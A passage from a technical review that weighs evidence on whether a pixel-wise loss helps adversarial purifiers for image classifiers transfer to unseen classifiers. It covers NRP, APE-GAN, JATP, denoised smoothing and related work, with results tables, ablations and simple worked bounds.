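NRP also protected Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects in an image. The perturbations came from a generator network trained using another classifier. The table gives results for the generator trained on ImageNet photographs, at 16/255. The classification figures are accuracy in per cent, and the others are average precision, for which higher is also better.

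| Task | Clean, no purifier | Clean, NRP | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
| Object detection | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Segmentation | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

Generators trained on comics or paintings gave similar results. With the paintings generator, detection rose from 14.8 to 54.3 and segmentation from 13.8 to 51.4. JPEG compression, a much simpler way to clean an image, never raised detection above 20 at this budget. However, NRP lowers detection and segmentation by 5.5 points each on clean images.

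This is strong defence transfer against oblivious attacks, and it cost relatively little to get. NRP took 28 hours to train on 4 graphics processors, while Naseer and colleagues put adversarial training of a ResNet-152 at 52 hours on 128. (As Zhou, Wang and colleagues later found, the protection fails against a white-box adaptive attack.)

We can't attribute any of these results to the pixel-wise loss specifically, because NRP differs from the guided denoiser in its loss, training attack, training photographs and architecture. The guided denoiser, a U-net by Liao and colleagues, subtracts a correction from the attacked image, whereas NRP generates the whole image. Naseer and colleagues gave NRP no direct connection from input to output because such a connection could carry adversarial noise past the purifier.

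### Removing one loss at a time

In an ablation, Naseer and colleagues retrained NRP several times, each time removing or replacing one part of the loss. They tested each version with the same adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, on clean images and under three of the attacks with smoothed gradients. Removing the pixel-wise loss reduced performance "slightly", but they plotted the results without giving exact values.

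This comparison isolates the pixel term, since the architecture and the training attack stay the same. The test classifier was not used to train the purifier. Among these mixed-loss purifiers, this is the most direct evidence that a pixel-wise loss helps with an unfamiliar classifier, though the benefit is small.

But a small improvement on one unfamiliar classifier doesn't necessarily mean better transfer. The pixel-wise loss may make P better at cleaning images in general, which would help a familiar classifier just as much. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the ablation with VGG-16, whose features guided the training. A slight drop could also be ordinary variation between training runs. And the ablation compares a weight of 0.01 with zero, so it doesn't show whether a larger weight would help more or do harm.

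Removing the feature loss had a far greater effect. Training no longer converged to anything useful, and the resulting defence was poor. Yet Shen and colleagues successfully used the remaining combination, a pixel-wise and a realism loss, for APE-GAN, with a similar ratio of weights (0.7 to 0.3, compared with NRP's 0.01 to 0.005). The failure therefore probably reflects NRP's set-up, with its harder training attacks and different loss scales, and doesn't prove that a purifier needs a feature loss.

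### Good transfer without a pixel term

Zhou, Gao and colleagues train their class-activation-feature denoiser without a pixel-wise loss. On CIFAR-10, they use a feature loss weighted at 1,000 and a realism loss weighted at 0.005. The feature loss compares the cleaned and original images using a VGG-19's last convolutional features and class weights.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues' attack-invariant denoiser uses an encoder to compress the attacked image into features. A second network is trained to identify the attack from those features, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The aim is to produce features that carry no trace of the attack and so also suit attacks not seen in training. Another loss pulls the features for every attack towards the same bell-shaped distribution. A decoder, trained with a pixel-wise loss and a realism loss, then rebuilds the image. None of these losses uses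 an image classifier, although the training attacks were generated using a ResNet-110.

Both teams transferred their denoisers to a Wide ResNet without retraining them. The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates in per cent. The DDN attack searches for small L2 changes, and the spatial attacks shift parts of the image slightly instead of adding noise.

| Attack | Class-activation: VGG-19 (training) | Class-activation: Wide ResNet | Attack-invariant: ResNet-110 (training) | Attack-invariant: Wide ResNet |
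|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 12.79 | 20.18 | 38.66 | 33.38 |
| The same, targeted | 10.58 | 12.45 | 20.43 | 23.73 |
| DDN | 9.24 | 7.84 | 14.64 | 9.20 |
| AutoAttack | 11.80 | 17.23 | 38.94 | 36.94 |
| Spatial | 18.19 | 18.16 | 36.81 | 29.46 |
| Spatial, targeted | 17.17 | 17.93 | 23.62 | 22.28 |

The attack-invariant denoiser lost almost none of its effectiveness when moved to a different classifier. Its error rate was lower on the Wide ResNet than on the ResNet-110 for five of the six attacks. The class-activation denoiser lost 7 points under projected gradient descent and 5 under AutoAttack, as one might expect, since it was trained with the VGG-19's features. It still protected the Wide ResNet better than the attack-invariant denoiser did against every attack in the table.

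Which denoiser transfers better therefore depends on the measure. The pixel-based one loses less protection when the classifier changes, but the other leaves the new classifier clearly better protected, which matters more to a defender. The comparison is weak evidence about pixel-wise losses as such, because the two denoisers also differ in architecture, training attack and training classifier. It does show that a defence can transfer well against oblivious attacks without a pixel term.

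Zhou, Liu and colleagues use a pixel-wise loss because they treat adversarial perturbations as a kind of noise, and this is the standard loss for removing noise. They add the realism loss because a pixel-wise loss tends to blur textures, which can itself cause misclassification. Their ablation removes each of the other three losses in turn, but never the pixel-wise one. Without the loss that hides the type of attack, the denoiser did much worse against unfamiliar attacks, so at least some of its success depends on a loss other than the pixel-wise one.

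### APE-GAN's changing classifiers

Shen and colleagues argued in 2017 that APE-GAN could protect a classifier without any knowledge of its architecture or weights. They trained one purifier per dataset on one-step attacks and tested it with several classifiers. On ImageNet, the purifier lowered Inception v3's error rate from 72.9% to 40.1% under a one-step attack. It lowered a ResNet-50's from 98.4% to 45.9% under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Without the purifier, the two classifiers' error rates on clean images were 22.9% and 24.4%.

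Shen and colleagues did not test APE-GAN without the pixel-wise loss. They also changed the attack whenever they changed the classifier, so the difference between 40.1% and 45.9% can't be attributed to the change of classifier alone.

Some of the attacks used to test APE-GAN were also very fragile. Rounding each pixel value to one of the usual 256 levels seriously weakened them, so the adversarial images had to be stored as decimal numbers. CIFAR-10 examples made with DeepFool on a ResNet-18 gave a DenseNet an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 9.9% on clean images. A purifier can disrupt such finely tuned perturbations by changing the image a little in almost any direction. APE-GAN's good results against these attacks are therefore weaker evidence for its loss than its results against the one-step attack, which makes larger changes.

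### Replacing a feature loss with a pixel-wise one

Zhou, Gao and colleagues also trained a version of their denoiser with a pixel-wise loss in place of the feature loss, keeping the realism loss, and found that it gave insufficient protection. Because this comparison replaces one loss with the other, it can't show how a denoiser trained with both would perform. They also report it only for the VGG-19, which favours the feature loss because the VGG-19's features had guided the training. A pixel-trained version might have compared better with the feature-trained one on the ResNet-50 or the Wide ResNet.

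In *AdvFilter*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) made a similar swap with two denoiser designs. One adds a predicted correction to each pixel. The other, a filtering denoiser, replaces each pixel with a weighted combination of its neighbours, using weights predicted separately for each pixel. Both use the same U-net apart from the final layer and train on the same 60,000 attacked images, with perturbation budgets from 0.0001 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

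The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-style photographs under a 40-step attack that does not account for the denoiser. A budget of 0.03 is just under the commonly used 8/255.

| Denoiser and loss | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Additive, pixel | 91.4% | 29.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Additive, feature | 90.6% | 53.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
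| Filtering, pixel | 92.8% | 48.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Filtering, feature | 90.9% | 54.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Filtering, pixel, strong training attacks only | 79.1% | 75.8% | 52.5% | 29.8% |

For the additive denoiser, the feature loss was clearly better at the smallest of these budgets. The denoiser trained with the pixel-wise loss hardly changed the result, and on CIFAR-10 the classifier's accuracy was identical with and without the denoiser at every budget. Perhaps the denoiser learned to leave the images almost untouched, which would be an extreme form of the undercorrection seen in Liao and colleagues' pixel guided denoiser.

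The two losses perform much more similarly with the filtering denoiser. The pixel-wise loss does better on clean photographs and at 0.03, while the feature loss does better at 0.001. Even at 0.001, the pixel-wise loss produces images closer to the originals, so lower pixel error again goes with worse classification. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the feature loss does much better. At 0.03, the ResNet-50 scores 75.6% with the feature loss and 14.9% with the pixel-wise loss. An experiment with only one dataset or one denoiser design could therefore have favoured either loss.

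Only the loss changes within each design, so the comparison isolates the effect of using a feature loss instead of a pixel-wise loss. It does not test whether the defence transfers to other models, because the ResNet-50 used to score the denoisers was also used to generate the training attacks and to extract the features for the feature loss.

The purifier in the last row of the table keeps the filtering design and the pixel-wise loss, but trains only on stronger attacks. At a budget of 0.01, accuracy rises from 0.4% to 52.5%, whereas switching from the pixel-wise to the feature loss made no difference. The stronger training attacks also lower accuracy on clean images by almost 14 points. If the strength of the training attacks alone can change the result this much, we can learn very little about the losses of two purifiers by comparing them when they trained on different attacks.

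## The claim that a pixel term improves defence transfer

The claim that a pixel-wise loss helps a defence to transfer comes from Zhou and colleagues' paper on joint adversarial training. They were trying to eliminate the robustness degradation effect, in which P makes an adversarially trained classifier easier to attack. Using the full model to generate the training examples had reduced the effect but not eliminated it.

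They blame the remaining damage on losses that ignore the full model's adversarial risk, its average loss when an attacker picks the worst allowed version of every image. A denoiser can restore its training images well and still have a high adversarial risk, because an attacker will look for images it restores badly.

### The loss and the training loop

Their method, Joint Adversarial Training based Pre-processing (JATP), trains P to lower this risk directly and adds a pixel-wise loss. Training repeats these steps:

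1. Take a batch of original images.
2. For each original x, look within the budget for the image x* whose features inside the full model are furthest from those of x.
3. Pass x* through P and T, and compute the adversarial loss of the full model.
4. Compute the pixel-wise loss, ‖P(x*) − x‖₂.
5. Combine the losses and adjust the weights of P, leaving T as it is.

The objective has two weighting constants, α = 5 and β = 3. As with NRP, one can infer little from such constants about how much each loss matters.

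Zhou and colleagues add the pixel-wise loss to JATP because T stays frozen. Only P learns, and the adversarial loss reaches it through T, so P may learn corrections that suit only T. That is a problem if a defender later puts P in front of a different classifier. In ordinary adversarial training, the network trained on the attacks is also the one that will be attacked, so a close fit between the two does no harm. Zhou and colleagues also reuse the architecture of NRP and repeat the reason Naseer and colleagues gave for its pixel-wise loss, which is that it smooths the image.

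### The same natural images for every classifier

Zhou and colleagues argue that a defence can transfer because different target models classify the same natural images, so a perfect restoration of those images would suit every model.

Chen and Lu later used similar reasoning to explain the success of DISCO, a purifier trained only on a pixel-wise loss. They argue that P(x′) ≈ x and therefore T(P(x′)) ≈ T(x). This would follow if P(x′) and x were exactly equal, but approximate equality is not enough. An adversarial example also satisfies x′ ≈ x, yet T gives the two images different labels. The argument therefore needs some limit on how much a small difference in the input can change a classifier's output.

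A Lipschitz constant provides one. Suppose that the cleaned image lies within a distance δ of the original, and that T's logits z have Lipschitz constant L, so that T can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most L. Then

‖z(P(x′)) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ Lδ.

This holds for any classifier that follows P. L varies with the classifier, but δ depends only on the two images, so in this sense a pixel-wise loss trains P for every classifier at once.

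To get from logits to labels, let m be the lead of the top logit over the runner-up on the original image. The worst case is one in which the top logit falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, and it narrows the lead by √2 · Lδ. The label is therefore safe if

δ < m / (√2 · L).

A lead of 5 gives the top class odds of about 148 to 1 against the runner-up. For that lead, the table shows the largest error, in steps out of 255, that P may leave in every pixel value while the guarantee still holds.

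| Lipschitz constant L | 32-by-32 colour image | 224-by-224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The bound is useful only when L is small. Sixteen layers that each amplify differences only slightly can together give an L of 18. For the larger image, the guarantee then covers an error of about an eighth of a step. Rounding colour values to whole numbers introduces a typical error of 0.29 steps, so P would have to restore the photograph more precisely than an ordinary image file can store it.

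(It is also a worst-case bound, so a cleaned image that falls outside the guarantee may still get the right label.)

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to react weakly to small changes around natural images, so the classifier may behave as though L were small near many originals, even if its L is large elsewhere. The argument from shared images is therefore most plausible for adversarially trained targets and least plausible for ordinary ones, which amplify small errors.

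### What a guided loss leaves free

The other half of the argument is that a guided loss, the alternative to a pixel term, does not limit errors that don't affect its own classifier, and those errors may affect a different classifier.

In a simple example, images have only two pixel values, and two classifiers each compute a single logit. Classifier A uses the weights (1, 0), and classifier B uses (0.6, 0.8). Both weight vectors have length 1, so both classifiers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. P trains with A and later protects B. The table shows what happens when P leaves different residuals (the cleaned image minus the original).

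| Residual | Pixel error (L2) | Shift in A | Shift in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| (0.54, 0.72) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The residual (0, 1) doesn't change A's logit, so a logit loss measured on A is already zero and training on it leaves P unchanged. The same residual moves B's logit by 0.8. Adding a pixel-wise loss trains P to shrink the second value, even though this has no effect on A's logit. If the residual falls to (0, 0.5), the shift in B's logit halves.

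In the last row, however, both classifiers do worse than for (0, 1) even though the pixel error is lower, because the residual now points exactly along B's weights. A smaller pixel error reduces the maximum possible damage to every classifier, but not necessarily the actual damage.

The classifier layer used to compute a guided loss affects how many directions in pixel space the loss leaves unconstrained. A linear CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits and 3,072 inputs, so changes along at least 3,062 independent directions have no effect on its logits. The same is true of a deep network's logits for very small changes. A middle layer with thousands of activations can respond to many more of these directions, at least weakly. JATP uses such a layer to find its training examples, so its adversarial loss may already leave less for a pixel-wise loss to correct than a loss on logits would.

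Two real classifiers are also unlikely to ignore completely different things, because they have learned from similar images. An error that has no effect on one may have little effect on the other. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser, trained without a pixel-wise loss, transferred well to a ResNet. The two-classifier example shows one way transfer can fail, but experiments are needed to show how often it does in practice.

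### Three unfamiliar classifiers

Zhou and colleagues trained JATP using the TRADES classifier, then placed it in front of three other classifiers without retraining. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under projected gradient descent computed through the full model. "Standard" means standard adversarial training.

| Pre-processing model | Standard | MMA | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
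| None | 43.29 | 43.56 | 48.54 |
| Guided denoiser | 7.86 | 9.09 | 10.97 |
| JATP | 41.65 | 41.73 | 46.75 |

Against a white-box attacker, JATP avoids about 95% of the damage that the guided denoiser does to each classifier.

All three classifiers are still less accurate with JATP than without any pre-processing, by 1.64, 1.83 and 1.79 percentage points. If the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, these gaps are probably too large to be sampling error, although another training run might have narrowed or widened them. A defender using one of these classifiers against this attack would do better without the pre-processing model.

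The pixel-wise loss also can't explain JATP's improvement over older denoisers, because NRP and APE-G (APE-GAN) had one too and still did far worse on the same three targets. Unlike both, JATP makes its adversarial examples through the full model and minimises adversarial risk, and these changes probably account for most of the gain.

The results for the older denoisers weakly support the claim. All three were almost equally bad under AutoAttack with the TRADES classifier, which they had trained with. With unfamiliar classifiers, APE-G, which has no classifier in its loss, did best, and the guided denoiser did worst. The guided denoiser's accuracy fell by at least 6 points, even though these classifiers were tested with projected gradient descent, which is normally easier to withstand than AutoAttack. We would expect this if the guided denoiser had left errors that made the other classifiers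 fail but not the TRADES classifier. But the denoisers differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a pixel term, and the change of attack makes the comparison even less reliable.

### A pre-processor that does nothing

A pre-processing model that returns every image unchanged would beat JATP on all three targets, because it would get the scores in the "None" row. Its pixel error would also be fairly low, because no pixel in the attacked image differs from the original by more than 8/255.

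This makes a good result on adversarially trained targets harder to interpret. Such a classifier already resists many changes of up to 8/255. If it gives the right label to every image within that distance of x, P does no harm as long as P(x*) also stays within that distance. P can meet this condition by cleaning the image well or by barely changing it.

A pixel-wise loss might therefore raise P's scores with classifiers it wasn't trained with by making P change images less. This behaviour transfers well because it doesn't depend on any classifier, but it adds no protection. Liao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that pixel-wise training produced denoisers that changed images little. It is uncertain whether the pixel-wise loss had this effect in JATP, because P also had to lower the adversarial loss.

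A small L2 distance doesn't guarantee that P(x*) stays within 8/255 at every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, an error of 100/255 in one colour value has the same L2 length as an error of 1.8/255 in all 3,072 values. The first error is outside the range that the classifier trained on and the second is well inside it, but JATP's pixel-wise loss is the same for both.

Ordinary classifiers would provide a clearer test. A pre-processor that does nothing leaves them with almost no accuracy under projected gradient descent, so any accuracy that remained would have to come from P. They would also be a harder test of the argument from shared images, because small remaining perturbations can harm them more.

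### Removing the pixel-wise loss

Zhou and colleagues also trained P without the pixel-wise loss. They report that the defence then transferred less well to other target models, as their argument predicts. This ablation is the most direct support for the claim, since the method is otherwise the same, and the attacker in their tests knows about P. Naseer and colleagues had earlier run a similar ablation of NRP against oblivious attacks and found only a slight effect.

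The only support for the claim is a single figure in one paper, and the targets in it are closely related. All are ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and they differ mainly in how the adversarial training was done. Adversarially trained networks also tend to share weaknesses, judging by how well attacks transfer between them, so what helps P protect one may help it protect another even without the pixel term. A transformer, or even a ResNet-18 without adversarial training, would differ more from the networks tested.

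As with NRP's ablation, the pixel-wise loss may simply improve P for every classifier. In the two-classifier example, by contrast, only B benefits. If removing the loss left the TRADES classifier's score unchanged and lowered the others' scores by 3 points, that would be good evidence for the argument about shared images.

Zhou and colleagues' paper also includes a variant of JATP that is trained jointly with its target. This variant shows how well P and T can work as a pair, but it can't support the claim about transfer, because the target was used in training. It also loses much of the practical appeal of pre-processing, because each classifier needs its own training run.

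### Later tests

No other group seems to have repeated the JATP ablation. Later work on purifiers tests parts of the argument, though usually not as its main aim.

*ADBM* (2024) trains a diffusion-based purifier on adversarial noise and tests it across classifiers that differ much more from each other. It trains the purifier on CIFAR-10 with noise from one Wide ResNet, WRN-70-16, then places it in front of a smaller Wide ResNet and a vision transformer without retraining. Its accuracy under attack was comparable to that of purifiers trained directly with those two classifiers. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because adversarial noise itself transfers between models. If so, the defence transfers because of the training examples, since a purifier that has learned to remove noise that fools many classifiers will protect many classifiers, whatever loss it was trained with. The experiment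 didn't vary the loss, so it can't show how much the loss contributed.

Chen and Lu provide more direct evidence on pixel-wise training. DISCO extracts features for each pixel with a network originally built to enlarge images, and learns to minimise the L1 distance between the cleaned and original images. Chen and Lu's own purifier, MAEP, adds the same loss to a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. They trained MAEP on CIFAR-10 and applied it directly to ImageNet, where it outperformed diffusion-based purifiers trained on ImageNet.

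This transfer is demanding because the photographs are larger, the classes are different and the classifier has to change. The result also fits the idea that a purifier trained without a classifier in its loss can learn something general about removing perturbations. But the attacks were non-adaptive, and the rival purifiers used a different kind of model. Chen and Lu attribute much of the rivals' weakness to the way they pull images towards their training data, which may not help a classifier trained on recoloured and rotated images. The comparison therefore shows that purifiers trained with a pixel-wise loss can transfer well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that loss.

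Their measurements of image quality also show that the Lipschitz bound can explain little of this success. On peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error in which higher is better, ImageNet images purified by MAEP scored 34.80 and those purified by the diffusion-based DiffPure scored 25.50. These scores correspond to typical errors of roughly 4.6 and 13.5 steps out of 255 per pixel value. MAEP's typical error is thus slightly larger than the largest change an attacker could make with a budget of 4/255, which is enough to fool an ordinary classifier most of the time. If classifiers still label MAEP's images correctly, its errors must point in mostly harmless directions. An L1 loss does not enforce this, although errors such as slight smoothing may be inherently harmless to many classifiers.

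In *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023) give more weight to the size of the leftover perturbation. They derive a relation between the perturbation's size and its power to attack a simplified classifier, and conclude that a purifier should keep it small. Their purifier hides each patch of the image in turn and rebuilds it from the others, so that the perturbation in a patch can't pass directly to the same place in the output.

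However, Liu and colleagues say that pixel-wise losses alone fall short because of error amplification, so they combine one with a perceptual loss, which compares features. During training, they also randomly mix parts of the attacked image back into the purified one before computing those features. This trains the purifier to make the purified parts compensate for whatever it fails to remove. The pixel-wise loss serves yet another purpose here, keeping fine details that a perceptual loss tends to lose. In tests against nine attacks, the purifier did well with all three ImageNet classifiers, but that result is for the two losses and the mixing together.

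*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) shares JATP's central idea of training the purifier adversarially. It tests several purifiers and classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the smaller ImageNette, and reports good protection against attacks that the purifier had not trained on. However, a purifier could generalise to new attacks and still depend heavily on one classifier. Testing a method with several classifiers is also weaker evidence of defence transfer than moving one trained purifier between them.

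The lead researcher behind JATP later took a different approach to white-box attacks. In *Eliminating Adversarial Noise via Information Discard and Robust Representation Restoration*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) still describe denoisers as liable to fail, and even to do harm, when the attacker has full access. They argue against relying solely on a learned mapping from attacked images to natural ones. Their defence breaks up the spatial pattern of the perturbation by covering the image with complementary masks, so each masked copy lacks what the other keeps. Guided denoisers then restore the features that support a robust prediction. They report that this method reverses the harm denoisers do, whereas JATP had only come close to doing so on its three unfamiliar targets.

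## Pixel pre-training and the number of surrogate classifiers

In JATP, a single classifier guided the training of P. A defender who can't inspect the target model could instead use several surrogates, since an error that doesn't affect one may affect another. *Denoised smoothing* (2020) describes a defence that suits this situation. Salman et al. trained some denoisers with one surrogate and others with 14, and the benefit of pixel-wise training depended on how many surrogates they used.

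These denoisers don't remove adversarial perturbations. They remove random noise that the defender has added on purpose, in order to get a mathematical guarantee.

### A vote over noisy copies

Denoised smoothing builds on randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier f less sensitive to small changes in its input. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the copies through f and chooses the most common label. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.25 means typical changes of about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, far more than most attackers make. A small adversarial perturbation hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of their labels.

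Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved what that limit is. Suppose that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x with probability p, and that p is more than 1/2. The vote then gives the same label to every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.25 and f gives the winning label to 90% of noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and R ≈ 0.32. (The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up label, and gives a larger radius when several labels split the remaining votes.)

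To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible f, meaning the one that loses the most votes to a perturbation δ while still giving the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies of x. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose decision boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share of winning votes falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 reduces the share of votes from 90% to about 68%. A perturbation of length 0.32 reduces it to 50%, where the winning class could change. Every other f loses fewer votes.

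A radius of 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each to change by about 1.5 steps out of 255. An L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, more than five times the radius. But the guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including adaptive ones, because the theorem assumes nothing about f. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), one reviewer wanted evidence that the defence survives an attacker with access to the denoiser. The theorem already covers this case, since f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier.

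The defender doesn't know p exactly and has to estimate it from the votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and replaced p with a lower bound that had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Using fewer copies takes less time but limits the radius, even when every vote agrees. With σ = 0.25 and the same 0.1% risk, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of about 0.38, and 100,000 certify about 0.95.

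### Putting a denoiser in front of f

An ordinary classifier has rarely seen images this noisy and labels them badly, so the vote is often wrong or too close to certify much. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training f on noisy images. Denoised smoothing keeps the classifier T frozen and cleans each noisy copy with P before T sees it. (Some recent systems, such as the one in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), use a diffusion model as the denoiser.)

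The usual score is certified accuracy at a given radius, the percentage of test images that the vote labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The defender computes it without an attack, by adding noise to ordinary test images and counting votes, so a good P is one that helps T label noisy images consistently.

The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about denoisers for attacked images. Leftover Gaussian noise harms a classifier much less than leftover adversarial noise does, so we expect a pixel-wise loss to look better in these experiments than it does on attacked images.

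### Pixels, predictions, or pixels and then predictions

Salman and colleagues trained P in three ways. Write n for the Gaussian noise and F for the classifier that guides the training.

| Training | What P minimises, on average | Needs a classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | ‖P(x + n) − x‖² | no |
| Stability | cross-entropy between F's prediction for P(x + n) and its label for x | yes |
| Hybrid | the pixel loss, then the stability loss | only for fine-tuning |

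The stability loss is a guided loss that needs no true labels. It uses cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, with F's prediction for the original image as the target. If F misclassifies a robin as a thrush, P learns to preserve that error.

A defender with access to the target model can use it as F. Otherwise, F must be one or more surrogates, and the stability loss trains P to preserve their predictions instead of the target's. The pixel loss is the same in both cases.

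### One surrogate or fourteen

On CIFAR-10, the target was a ResNet-110 that had not been used to train the denoisers. Denoisers trained with the stability loss alone needed many surrogate classifiers to work well with this target, and the team used 14. The hybrid denoiser, which was trained to restore pixels before it was trained with a classifier, transferred well with only one surrogate.

The two single-logit classifiers, A with weights (1, 0) and B with weights (0.6, 0.8), can show how this might happen. Suppose an untrained P leaves a residual of (1, 1) in a two-pixel image, and pixel training reduces it to (0.2, 0.2) but can't reduce it further. P is trained with A and later protects B.

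| Training | Final residual | Shift in A | Shift in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel only | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Stability with A only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 |
| Pixel, then stability with A | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Stability with A and another surrogate, weights (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the hybrid, pixel training first reduces the error that does not affect A's logits, and fine-tuning does not change it. With a second surrogate, however, pixel training is unnecessary here, because only a perfect restoration leaves both surrogates' logits unchanged.

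Real images have far too many values for even 14 surrogates to determine them all, so the surrogates can help only if a classifier not used in training responds to much the same errors as they do. The example also makes the hybrid look better than it would be in practice, because a real denoiser uses the same weights for many pixels, so fine-tuning with one surrogate can disturb values that have no effect on that surrogate's output.

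With 14 surrogates, the stability loss alone gave the best results of the three at σ = 0.25, so pixel pre-training isn't always the better choice. But the successful hybrid had only one surrogate, so this doesn't show that pre-training does harm when there are many. A fairer test would give both denoisers the same number of surrogates and increase it gradually.

At σ = 0.50, the pixel-only denoiser did best at small radii. At this noise level, a certified radius of 0.25 requires only 69% of the votes, compared with 84% at σ = 0.25. The pixel-only denoiser therefore gave more images a modest majority for the right label. Its advantage did not extend to larger radii, which require larger majorities, and no training scheme was best throughout.

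The number of surrogates also matters because the defender has to obtain each one. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that training surrogate classifiers breaks the promise of avoiding retraining, and this objection is much stronger for 14 surrogates than for one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) add in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* that a defender must know what kind of model the target is to choose a sensible surrogate, and they give medical imaging as a case where the defender may lack the expertise.

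### ImageNet and four commercial services

The next table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, that Salman reports for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "Unseen" means the defender could not inspect the classifier when training P.

| Classifier and defence | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
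| CIFAR-10, unseen | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, with access | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| ImageNet, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, unseen | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet, with access | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |

On ImageNet, training without access to the ResNet-50 classifier lowers certified accuracy only slightly, from 33% to 31% at a radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it drops from 41% to 20% at the same radius, so even the better ways of training without access left a large gap. The CIFAR-10 figures at the largest radii are barely informative, because a classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10% at any radius.

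Retraining the classifier still works better. Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the gap left the method far from useful, while another considered it small and acceptable for a first attempt at certifying pre-trained classifiers.

Salman and colleagues also tested their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, run by Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the models behind them. Denoisers with stability fine-tuning matched or beat the pixel-only ones on all four services, so guidance from surrogates was useful even for unknown classifiers. But the test used only 100 images. At that sample size, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a narrow win on any one service could easily be luck.

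A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the hybrid certified larger radii than the pixel-only denoiser even though its output looked more corrupted. The explanation is probably the one Liao and colleagues gave for their guided denoiser, whose images were likewise noisier but easier to classify.

### Keeping the pixel loss during training

The hybrid scheme uses the pixel loss only in pre-training. During fine-tuning, no term keeps P's output close to the original pixels, so long enough fine-tuning could erase the benefit. JATP instead keeps the pixel-wise loss throughout training as a regulariser (an extra term that discourages solutions that fit the training set-up too closely).

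Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*, offer the clearest evidence for a regulariser with only one guiding classifier. They trained networks to restore ImageNet photographs, including some with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and then tested the restored images on other classifiers, with no attacker and no vote. One version minimised a pixel-wise loss plus a classification loss through a frozen classifier. Another trained the denoiser on the pixel-wise loss alone and added a second network after it, trained on the classification loss alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent when a ResNet-18 guided the training.

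| Training | ResNet-18 (guide) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel loss only | 61.9 | 68.0 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 60.9 |
| Pixel and classification loss together | 65.1 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| Second network, classification loss only | 65.2 | 69.4 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 40.3 |

The two guided versions work equally well for the ResNet-18 and almost equally well for three of the unfamiliar classifiers. But for VGG-16, the version with no pixel-wise loss on its final output does 20 points worse than a denoiser trained without a classifier. VGG-16 still scored only 46.7% to 52.3% when any of the other three classifiers guided the training instead of the ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second network "overfits" to its guide because no pixel-wise loss constrains its output.

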